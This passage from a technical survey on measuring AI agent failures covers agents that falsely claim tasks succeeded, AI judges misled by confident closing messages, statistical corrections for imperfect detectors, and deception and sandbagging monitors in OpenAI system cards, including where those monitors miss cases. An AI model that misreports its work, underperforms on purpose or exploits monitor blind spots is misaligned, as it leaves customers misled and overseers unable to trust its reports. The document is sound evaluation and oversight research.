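| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | Honest failures, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
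|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | About 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | About 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | About 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, both the simulated customer and the agent could inspect and change the system. This may have discouraged false claims, but telecom was the only domain with this setup, so the cause could be something else. False successes also varied widely by model, making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview's. The Qwen model's reasoning often contained arguments that an action must have worked, with no check that it had.

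On AppWorld, agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. These figures exclude runs that stopped without a status and two agent designs that could only report success.

The phrase search behind the tau2-bench label doesn't check whether the agent's claim is false. An agent that cancels the wrong order and truthfully reports the cancellation would count as a false success, even though its statement agrees with the tool result and so isn't a contradiction. A person agreed with the labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200, but that mostly confirms which messages claim success.

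Advani then tested how well GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, acting as judges, could tell false successes from real ones in tau2-bench. Each judge had to say whether the agent had completed the task, and some prompts included a checklist or asked the judge to go through the run turn by turn. The best combination of judge and prompt, Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed, reached an AUROC of only 0.640. With the message included, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.576, which suggests that confident wording misled it.

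A simple text classifier did much better. It counted words and pairs of words, combined the counts with decision trees, and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. On AppWorld, a similar classifier that used the sequence of calls reached 0.95.

Because phrases in the closing message determined the tau2-bench labels, the classifier might merely have relearned those phrases. Advani ran three checks for this circularity:

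- Removing the 30 most telling words and phrases reduced AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939, on a random split of the runs.
- Training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone.
- On AppWorld, the labels came from the database record and the classifier read only the calls, so the two had no text in common.

The first two make simple copying of phrases unlikely. But a random split puts runs of the same task in both training and test data, so the classifier could partly have learned which tasks tend to fail. The 0.83 is therefore the better estimate.

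The AppWorld results are less useful than they look. Every run in that comparison had failed, and the classifier had to tell false claims of success from honest admissions of failure, which a program could do by reading the agent's status. The judges scored no better than 0.54 on the same comparison, but they were asked whether the agent had completed its task. The correct answer was "no" every time, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5.

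Another comparison is also unfair to the judges. Advani reports that reviewing the top 10% of tau2-bench runs would find 72% of false successes with the classifier but only 13% with the best judge. The classifier's precision was 50% and the judge's was 58%, which implies that false successes made up about 7% of the runs the classifier scored and about 45% of those the judge scored. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its set could have found only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the failure is, so the AUROC figures still show that the classifier does better on tau2-bench.

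The classifier doesn't transfer well to new domains, though. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, it scored between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised a simpler version's score to 0.79, and adding 100 raised it to 0.83.

### Why the two studies disagree about judges

A 14-billion-parameter model found every hidden fault in one study, while larger models did only slightly better than chance in the other. The size of the judge can't explain this gap, but three other differences between the studies probably do.

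First, the judges had different questions to answer. Mohammadi's step judge had the written procedure, a list of possible faults and instructions to check each step, while Advani's judges had to decide whether the whole task was complete.

Detection also depends on the available evidence. In the simulated refund desk, the eligibility tool returns the authorised amount, so the trace shows the correct action. In tau2-bench, success depends on the final state of a database, and the conversation may not show what that state should be. But missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.632 even when Advani gave it the full task specification, including the expected actions.

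Finally, Mohammadi planted one clear fault in each run, whereas Advani used natural failures. The step judge's poor results on real early stops suggest this difference is large. The studies agree on one point, as the step judge accepted most invented promises and Advani's judges accepted most confident claims. Judges seem much better at checking actions against a procedure than a reply against the evidence.

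Newer judges do well at the first of these tasks. For *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted violations of written guidelines in 318 customer service conversations, choosing ones that another AI judge had missed. Across three industries, GPT-5 caught 78% to 84% of the violations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 82% to 90%, and Gemini 3 Pro caught 91% to 95%. Size again mattered less than preparation. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model caught 26% to 32% before training on 1,400 synthetic examples and 87% to 89% afterwards.

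The judges assessed whole conversations correctly much less often, between 21% and 57% of the time for the three leading models. This is partly because every turn has to be right, and a judge that is right on 92% of turns will manage that in only about a quarter of 17-turn conversations. The judges also had to name the guideline that applied to each turn, and GPT-5's most common mistake was choosing the wrong one. In 70% of the violations it missed, it had matched the turn to a different part of the procedure. Asking a judge about one rule at a time would probably avoid many of these errors.

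Judging the final outcome is easier when the judge can see it. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judges of agents operating a phone were right about task success in 88% to 95% of runs on three benchmarks. These judges saw screenshots, and their errors included cases where a change, such as a deleted database entry, didn't appear on the screen. None of these experiments repeats Advani's test with a newer judge, so the problem with confident closing messages may remain.

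### Run length as a benchmark

A detector can appear to recognise failures when it is only responding to run length. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 660 τ-bench runs by a small Llama agent, of which only 64 succeeded.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| AI judge (Mistral, 24 billion parameters) | 0.433 |
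| Distance of the agent's internal activations from those in successful runs | 0.787 |

Counting steps worked far better than using the AI judge, which labelled 99% of the runs as failures. Successful and failed runs could both end with a polite transfer to a person, so the transcript often didn't show whether a run had succeeded. The method based on internal activations did best, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies using a commercial model usually lack.

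Transcript length alone is an unreliable signal of failure. Failed runs tended to be longer in the airline domain, where length had an AUROC of 0.740, but slightly shorter in retail, where the AUROC was 0.456. Length is more useful as a benchmark, because an expensive judge that can't beat the step count in the same domain probably isn't adding much.

The same caution applies to detectors that name the step where a run went wrong. In three groups of runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and the labels marked the step where they gave up as the decisive one. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the failed runs and could confirm a step that made the goal unreachable in only 11% of them.

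### Results by type of failure

A judge's overall detection rate can hide large differences between types of failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports that a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge caught 55% of planted failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. The judge caught all 21 cases where the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases with corrupted tool results. A statistical monitor trained to detect departures from healthy runs caught all the corrupted results in the same collection.

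Two simple rules were more accurate than the monitor on a set of tasks where the agent had to gather figures and report a total. One rule recalculated the total from the agent's tool results, and the other checked whether the agent had made every required call.

| Detector | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
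| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the rules after inspecting failures in these same runs, so he also tested them, unchanged, on 120 later runs. The rules caught 54% and 93% of failures and again raised no false alarms. The tasks suit rules unusually well because a program can calculate the correct total from the tool results, as long as those results are right.

### Choosing a detector for each behaviour

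The evidence favours rules wherever the fault appears in a tool call, and AI judges for the text that rules can't interpret.

| Behaviour | Main detector | Where an AI judge helps | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | Rule on the order and results of tool calls | Steps that happen in conversation, such as asking for consent | Steps missing from the rules |
| Assumed fact | Search for the source of each value | Paraphrased or inferred values | A genuine value used for the wrong purpose |
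| Contradiction in an action | Rule comparing the action with the authorised value | Instructions written in free text | Errors in the tool result itself |
| Contradiction in a reply | AI judge with one claim and the relevant tool results | It is the main detector | Plausible promises |

For skipped steps, an AI judge adds little to rules if the trace contains every relevant call. It is more useful for finding steps the rules don't cover. A team could run one on a small sample of traces each month and turn its valid findings into new rules.

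A combination of detectors is well suited to finding assumed facts. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) first checks each argument against a record of what a simulated user has disclosed, then clears any flagged value whose exact text appears in the conversation. Only the remaining flags go to a large AI judge, which decides whether the agent could reasonably have inferred the value. This keeps the cost down, but the judge can only remove false flags, so if the first check misses 20% of the invented values, the combination will miss at least 20%. Someone still has to read a sample of unflagged runs to find them.

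The definition must also be the same at every stage. Elkoussy and Perez used a rule and a judge to check whether the files an agent had opened supported its answers. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, but kappa was only 0.09. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, because the judge required support for every factual claim.

The best way to check an agent's claim that an action succeeded is to look outside the trace. If the agent says it issued a refund, a script can check the payment system for the refund and its amount. A script can also check a status flag in the reply, if there is one. If neither check is possible, a text classifier trained on the company's own runs can select the most suspicious runs for a person to read.

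Other claims in replies are the hardest to check. A sensible approach is to give the judge one claim at a time, with the tool results that might support it, but Mohammadi did not test this. A team that adopts this approach should first add false promises to replies from its own clean runs and give the judge both versions. It should use many different promises, because the step judge would have looked perfect on a test with only the voucher promise.

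## Turning flags into a rate

To turn flags into a rate, a team has to divide them by the right number of opportunities and then correct for the detector's mistakes. Either step can change the result by more than a typical improvement to the agent would.

### Runs, opportunities and task mix

Suppose the refund desk's agent handles 10,000 runs a week, 2,500 of which involve a refund, and skips the eligibility check in 100 of them. That is 1% of runs and 4% of opportunities. If a bad batch of kettles doubles the number of refund runs to 5,000 while the total stays at 10,000, the agent will skip about 200 checks. The rate per run doubles to 2%, but the rate per opportunity stays at 4% because the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

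Opportunities can also differ in difficulty. In this example, the agent skips more checks when a refund covers several items, so a sale that brings in more of those refunds can raise the rate of skipped checks.

| | One item | Several items | All refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 500 (12.0%) | 100 of 2,500 (4.0%) |
| After the sale | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 150 of 1,500 (10.0%) | 165 of 2,500 (6.6%) |

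The agent improved on both kinds of refund, but its overall rate rose from 4.0% to 6.6%. To compare the two periods fairly, the team can apply the new rates to the old mix of refunds, which gives 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 10.0% = 3.2%. The 6.6% is still the right figure for estimating how many customers the skipped checks affected.

The choice of unit can also change the apparent size of an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, in conversations users flagged for factual errors, the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. But its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. A contradiction count has the same problem, since an agent that quotes more figures in each reply has more chances to get one wrong.

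### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A detector flags some clean cases and misses some faulty ones. If r is the true rate and f the flagged rate, then

f = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r).

The first term is the faulty cases that the detector catches, and the second is its false alarms. Collecting the terms in r gives f = r × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity), and therefore

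true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate how often responses are correct, so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for a failure rate. A team that borrows figures from a paper should check which convention the paper uses, or the team may swap sensitivity and specificity.

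Suppose the detector flags 8% of refunds and has a sensitivity of 0.70.

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 8.8% |
| 0.96 | 6.1% |
| 0.94 | 3.1% |
| 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.90 | −3.3% |

At a specificity of 0.92, false alarms alone would account for all the flags. A rate can't be negative, so a negative result usually means the team has underestimated the specificity.

Small errors in specificity matter so much because most refunds are clean. Near the 6.1% estimate, a one-percentage-point error in specificity moves the result by about 1.4 points, while the same error in sensitivity moves it by less than 0.1. In an extreme case from *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommended products that don't exist, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

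### Labels from a random sample

The team can estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label a random sample of refunds without seeing the detector's flags. Suppose they label 320 of the week's 2,500 refunds.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Clean | 12 | 288 | 300 |

The sensitivity is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70 and the specificity is 288 ÷ 300 = 0.96. If the detector flags 8% of the other 2,180 refunds, the corrected rate is 6.1%.

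This estimate is much less certain than it looks, because both accuracy figures come from a small sample. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the variance:

variance = [f(1 − f) ÷ n + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp) ÷ m₀ + r² × se(1 − se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (se + sp − 1)²,

where se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of unlabelled cases, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled clean and faulty cases. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which here is 4.0 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. Treating the sensitivity and specificity as exact would give a misleading margin of 1.7 points. Running the detector on more refunds would barely help, since the margin would still be 3.7 points with an unlimited number of them.

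Teams often label only the flagged runs, because someone has to read those anyway. This measures precision but not how many faulty runs the detector missed. With the accuracy above, the detector would flag 200 of 2,500 refunds, and reviewers would confirm 106 of them as faulty, or 4.2% of all refunds. They would miss about 45 more faulty refunds among the 2,300 unflagged ones.

Labelling a sample of each group works better, if the team weights the results by group size. Suppose reviewers find 53 faulty refunds among 100 flagged ones, and two among 100 unflagged ones. If 8% of all refunds are flagged, the overall rate is 0.08 × 53% + 0.92 × 2% = 6.1%. If the team pooled the 200 labels as though they were a random sample, it would calculate a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 68%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a rate of −38%. Most of the labels should go to the unflagged group,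 because chance could easily have produced none or five faulty refunds there instead of two.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against reusing the examples used to tune the judge's prompt, because the judge will look more accurate on those than on others. He recommends at least 30 labels for each condition in a comparison. That is far too few for a rare failure, since if 6% of refunds are faulty, a sample of 30 would contain about two faulty ones.

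### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the same labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the flagged rate is from the human rate in the labelled sample, and subtracts that difference from the flagged rate elsewhere:

estimate = flagged rate in unlabelled cases − (flagged rate in labelled cases − human rate in labelled cases).

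For the refund desk, this is 8.0% − (8.1% − 6.25%) = 6.1%. False positives and false negatives offset each other, so only the net error affects the rate. In the study of recommended products, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which together shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the detector gets:

estimate = human rate in labelled cases + λ × (flagged rate in unlabelled cases − flagged rate in labelled cases).

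The estimate ignores the detector when λ is 0 and is ordinary PPI when λ is 1. The method chooses λ to minimise the estimate's variance, which gives a λ of about 0.45 here. The table compares the results from the same 320 labels, with approximate 95% margins.

| Method | Estimated rate | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.3% | ±2.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.1% | ±4.0 |
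| PPI | 6.1% | ±2.8 |
| PPI++ | 6.2% | ±2.2 |

Only PPI++ does better than ignoring the detector. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues tested their correction with seven AI judges on a public collection of users' votes between chatbots. No judge was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a smaller variance than an estimate from human labels alone. By their formula, a detector for a failure that affects 6% of cases would need a sensitivity and specificity of slightly over 95% each to do so.

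Arawjo expresses the benefit of PPI++ as an effective number of labels:

effective labels = m ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − m ÷ N)],

where m is the number of labelled cases, N is the total, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the flags and the human labels. Here ρ² is 0.34, so the 320 labels are worth about 456. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning the judge if it is below 0.2.

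A team may need the correction even when its judge agrees well with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, but comparisons using its raw labels still showed a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The labelled cases must also be a random subset of the cases in the estimate. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of PPI in AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. A team that labels extra runs whenever a week's results look bad would need a version of PPI designed for adaptive sampling.

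### Reusing old labels

Rogan–Gladen is less precise, but it can stay accurate when the true rate changes. Suppose the refund desk keeps its 320 labels and the rate of skipped checks later falls to 3%. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will flag about 6.0% of refunds. Rogan–Gladen then gives the correct 3.0%, whereas PPI gives 4.1% and PPI++, with the old weight, gives 5.3%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The PPI methods need fresh labels because they assume the old sample represents the new cases.

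However, a new agent can change the detector's accuracy as well as the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better on Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (percentage points) | 95% interval |
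|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen with shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its interval still excluded zero. PPI++ put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead. Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and checking whether they differ, but even that doesn't guarantee a good result. On mathematics questions, the check found no clear difference, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

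An AI judge can also change without notice when its provider updates the model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples. The examples never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. In a test where Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method correctly identified the cause in all 60 trials. But the fixed set contains no replies from a new agent, so it can't reveal whether an unchanged judge has trouble with them. After a major change to the agent, new examples need to be labelled.

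### OpenAI's production figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a published report on the new models' tests and risks, provides a real example of these problems. It describes a monitor that read models' private reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of production traffic. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5-thinking. A response counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for example by claiming work that the model never did.

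The two percentages are raw flag rates per response, not per agent run. OpenAI also reports a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%, but these come from a separate internal dataset of deceptive and honest conversations. If half of that dataset were deceptive, the monitor would have flagged about 20% of the honest conversations. It flagged only 2.1% of all GPT-5-thinking's production responses, so either fewer than a tenth of the conversations in the dataset were deceptive or the honest ones were unusually hard to classify. Either way, the 81% may not apply to production.

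If it does apply to o3, about 3.9% of o3's responses were correctly flagged deceptions and 0.9% were false alarms. With a recall of 84%, the true rate of deception would be about 4.6%, and the monitor would have flagged about 1% of honest responses. The result for GPT-5-thinking depends on what stayed the same between the two models.

| Assumption about the monitor on GPT-5-thinking | True rate | Precision |
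|---|---|---|
| Same precision and recall as on o3 | 2.0% | 81% |
| Same recall and false-alarm rate as on o3 | 1.4% | 55% |
| Same false-alarm rate, but recall of 50% | 2.3% | 56% |

The monitor is as accurate in the second row as in the first, and its precision drops only because deception is rarer. A precision figure measured on one model therefore shouldn't be applied to a less deceptive one. The drop in deception seems fairly robust, because with the same false-alarm rate, the monitor's recall would have to fall to about 26% for the two models to be equally deceptive.

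Later releases suggest that the monitor's accuracy varies between models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported a rate of 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, based on pre-release test traffic. A section added in April 2026 reported that a monitor caught far fewer cases of deliberate underperformance by GPT-5.2 Thinking than by GPT-5 Thinking. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that its software for removing personal details was creating false reports of fabricated facts, and that the effect differed between GPT-5.5 and the model before it. Changes like these could easily cause a half-point difference between two releases.

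The event definition was also a problem. GPT-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category of deception, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI notes that in many of these cases there were no relevant sources to cite. Those responses should arguably be left out of both the numerator and the denominator, because the model had no opportunity to fail in this way.

### Repeated users and tasks

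The margins above assume that every case is independent. In practice, one customer may send ten similar requests, and an agent that mishandles the first will probably mishandle the rest. If each customer contributes k runs, and c is the correlation between runs from the same customer, the effective sample size is

number of runs ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × c].

With 200 customers, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.2, 2,000 runs contain about as much information as 714 independent ones.

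When groups differ in size, resampling is an easier way to calculate the interval. A program draws whole customers at random, with replacement, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this method to a Rogan–Gladen correction. An AI judge compared 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of only 82 scientific papers, so the researchers resampled papers instead of pairs. They also redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time, because these were estimated from 70 and 94 labelled pairs.

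Running a detector several times on the same trace is similarly misleading. OpenAI reports that its monitor for GPT-5.5's coding work caught 97.6% of serious misbehaviour, after classifying each of 21 real transcripts ten times. Those 210 classifications cover only 21 examples of failure. Repetition makes the result for each transcript more stable but adds no new kinds of failure to the test.

### Zero observed failures

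If a team finds no failures in n independent cases, the true rate may still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

upper bound = 3 ÷ n.

After 300 clean cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean cases. These figures assume reviewers would have noticed every failure. If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.70 checked the cases instead and flagged none, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (0.70 × n), or 1.4% after 300 cases.

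OpenAI's monitor never triggered its highest severity level in the GPT-5.5 coding tests. If the tests had covered 10,000 independent runs and the monitor were perfect, the upper bound on the rate of failures at that level would be 0.03%. But OpenAI couldn't measure the monitor's recall at that level because its own traffic contained no such failures, and recall was 69% on 63 borderline cases one level down. The bound also applies only to the kind of work in the sample. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the same warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

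### Enough runs to see a change

Suppose a new prompt appears to cut the rate of skipped checks from 6% to 4%, and reviewers have labelled every case correctly.

| Opportunities before and after | Skipped checks | 95% interval for the reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 each | 30, then 20 | −0.7 to 4.7 |
| 2,000 each | 120, then 80 | 0.7 to 3.3 |

With 500 opportunities a week, the comparison is inconclusive, because a slight increase would also fit the data. With 2,000, the improvement is clear. The team needs about 1,900 opportunities in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size, and with 500 the chance is only about 30%. A desk with 500 refunds a week would therefore have to compare four-week periods.

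An imperfect detector increases the number of opportunities needed. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.96, a fall in the true rate from 6% to 4% lowers the flagged rate only from 8.0% to 6.6%. Detecting that change takes about 6,100 opportunities in each period, more than three times as many as a perfect detector would need, even if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both periods.

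Over longer periods, though, the task mix is more likely to change. Running both versions at once and assigning requests to them at random avoids this problem. OpenAI did this to measure sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too readily. In early tests on live traffic, it sampled responses at random and found that the rate for GPT-5's main model was 69% lower than for GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

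Teams also create false alarms by checking too often. A test's 5% error rate holds only if the team runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. When Li simulated the common practice of repeating the test on a rolling window after every new observation, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed. He recommends tests designed for continuous monitoring, but a small team could more simply fix the dates of its comparisons in advance.

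Combining all tasks into one rate can hide a real change. In another of Li's experiments, quality fell on a single topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected the drop, but a monitor that combined the topics never did, even when a strong judge scored 30% of the items. But finer splits make each rate noisier, so the refund desk would probably do best to track only two groups, refunds for one item and refunds for several, since it already knows that their rates differ.

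## Measuring from incomplete records

Correcting for a detector's mistakes doesn't help if the trace lacks the events the detector needs. Missing events usually bias the counts in a predictable direction. A detector identifies assumed facts and skipped steps by what is absent from the trace, so gaps tend to raise those two counts. Gaps tend to lower the count of contradicted tool results, because detecting a contradiction requires both conflicting items to be in the trace.

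Suppose the refund desk's agent makes 1,000 refund calls in a month and skips the eligibility check before 40 of them. Before another 100, it hands the check to a second agent, which runs it but whose calls nobody logs. The detector flags all 140 calls, giving a skip rate of 14% instead of 4%. The agent also misquotes 20 refund amounts, but in six cases the right amount is missing from the log because the tool result was cut off, so the detector can find at most 14 of the misquotes.

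### Six common gaps

| Gap | Assumed facts | Skipped steps | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated tool results | Too high | Too high if the rule depends on the missing text | Too low |
| Unlogged sub-agents | Too high | Too high | Too low |
| Hidden reasoning | Slightly too low | Almost unaffected | Almost unaffected |
| Compressed context, if the log keeps only the summary | Too high | Too high | Too low |
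| Compressed context, if the log keeps everything | Too low | Almost unaffected | Almost unaffected, but the cause may be forgetting |
| Deleted logs | Either direction | Either direction | Either direction |
| Missing final state | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected, but false successes go uncounted |

Some logging software truncates tool results on purpose. *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) describes PROBE, a system for recovering failed coding runs. PROBE shortens long outputs and merges repeated messages, which makes errors easier to find, but any value the agent took from the deleted text will look invented.

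When a tool result in the log is incomplete, a team should check whether the log or the harness shortened it. If the harness shortened it before the agent received it, the log is accurate, and any value the agent gives from the missing part is a guess. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that use simulation software, makes this distinction. The study reran 11,007 simulator calls from stored traces and recorded separately whether a simulation had produced the right value, whether the agent had seen it, and whether the agent had used it in the answer. It classed correct answers as unsupported if the agent had never seen the value.

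Sub-agents are helpers that the main agent starts for part of a task. Even when a team logs their calls, the records may end up in different places. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so following a request means joining the logs first. Passing a shared trace identifier from agent to agent would make joining them much easier. Without it, a lookup by one agent and a payment by another will look like a payment made without a lookup.

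Hidden reasoning has a limited effect on the three counts, because the detectors mostly compare tool calls, tool results and replies. A few assumptions appear only in the reasoning, such as that a number in the request is an order number rather than an amount. The main loss is that reviewers can't read the reasoning, which can help them work out why an agent skipped a check.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in long runs the harness periodically replaces the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. Anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, on average, about one of three rules is missing after the first compaction and about two are missing after the tenth.

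When an agent's context is compacted and the log contains only the summary, the agent's earlier lookups are missing and its later actions seem unsupported. With the full conversation in the log, a source search can find a value that the agent could no longer see, and so count a lucky guess as supported. Logging each compaction as an event, together with its summary, would let the detector reconstruct what the agent could see.

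Deleted logs can bias the counts in either direction, depending on which runs survive. If engineers save mainly the traces of runs that went wrong, all three rates will be too high. Deleting logs by age is more common, and it removes the baseline a team needs for comparison. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examines Agentverse, a hosting platform that keeps only a rolling window of recent log entries and offers no searchable history.

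Finally, the trace may not include the state of the system after the run. If the refund tool returns "success" but the payment fails an hour later, the agent's message confirming the refund matches the trace but still misleads the customer.

Privacy rules can create several of these gaps at once. SyFI's *TraceLab*, a tool for sharing agent traces, reduces each step to details such as the model, token counts, tool names and timing. A team with only this record could tell if a refund call had no earlier eligibility call, but if there was one, the team couldn't tell whether it was for the same kettle. The team also couldn't count assumed facts or contradicted tool results.

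### Finding the cause in a partial trace

A partial trace is often enough to detect a failure but not to find its cause. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested this with 312 traces of simulated workflows, 216 of which contained a planted fault. In each faulty run, one component chose a reference to the wrong record. Several steps later, another component updated that record, and a final check reported the mismatch. Five models had to say whether each run had failed and name the step that introduced the error. The table gives detection as an F1 score, calculated the same way as Ask-F1.

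| Contents of the trace | Detection (F1) | Correct step named |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata, or only fields with a direct OpenTelemetry equivalent | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Order, type and status of events only | 82.7–100% | 0% |

With the OpenTelemetry fields, the models blamed the wrong update in 99% of cases because it was the most visible symptom. In another test, Zhu and Pu removed only the content of the components' decisions, including the chosen reference, and no model found the right step in any run.

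The near-perfect detection is unlikely to carry over to a refund desk, because each of these traces included the result of a check on the final state, which production traces often lack. But finding the cause is also hard in natural failures. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. When they removed the agents' inputs and configuration, leaving only the outputs, their best method for static traces identified the decisive step in 17% of runs, down from 30%. They also judged that at least 21% of cases in an older, outputs-only collection of 184 failures lacked enough evidence to identify the cause reliably.

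AI judges tend to name a cause even when the trace doesn't contain enough evidence to identify one. Zhu and Pu created pairs of traces that looked identical to the model but had different origins, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. The instructions included this option, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. Telling the models to rule out alternative origins first lowered GPT-5.5's rate to 38.9% and Claude Opus 5's to zero, but had no effect on DeepSeek or Qwen. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to withhold answers that the trace did support, with the rate rising from 24.3% to 34.0%.

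### Reporting unknown cases

A detector that can only return "fault" or "no fault" has to count cases with missing records as one or the other. It is better to add a third result, "unknown", and report the rate as a range. Suppose that, of 1,000 refund calls, 850 have an eligibility check, 30 clearly lack one, and 120 are unknown because a sub-agent log is missing. Before any correction for detector error, the rate of skipped checks is between 3% (30 of 1,000) and 15% (150 of 1,000).

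Dropping the unknown cases would give 30 of 880, or 3.4%. This is a good estimate only if the 120 runs resemble the others, which is doubtful if the agent uses sub-agents mainly for complicated orders. A range as wide as 3% to 15% is usually a reason to fix the logging before paying people to label more runs.

The weekly report should list the share of unknown cases separately. If a team counts unknown cases as faults and later repairs the sub-agent logs, its reported fault rate could fall from 15% to 4% without any change in the agent.

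### Logs that nobody reads

A log can also contain the necessary evidence without anyone noticing it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner by WhatsApp and Discord. Despite 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks, each failure went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

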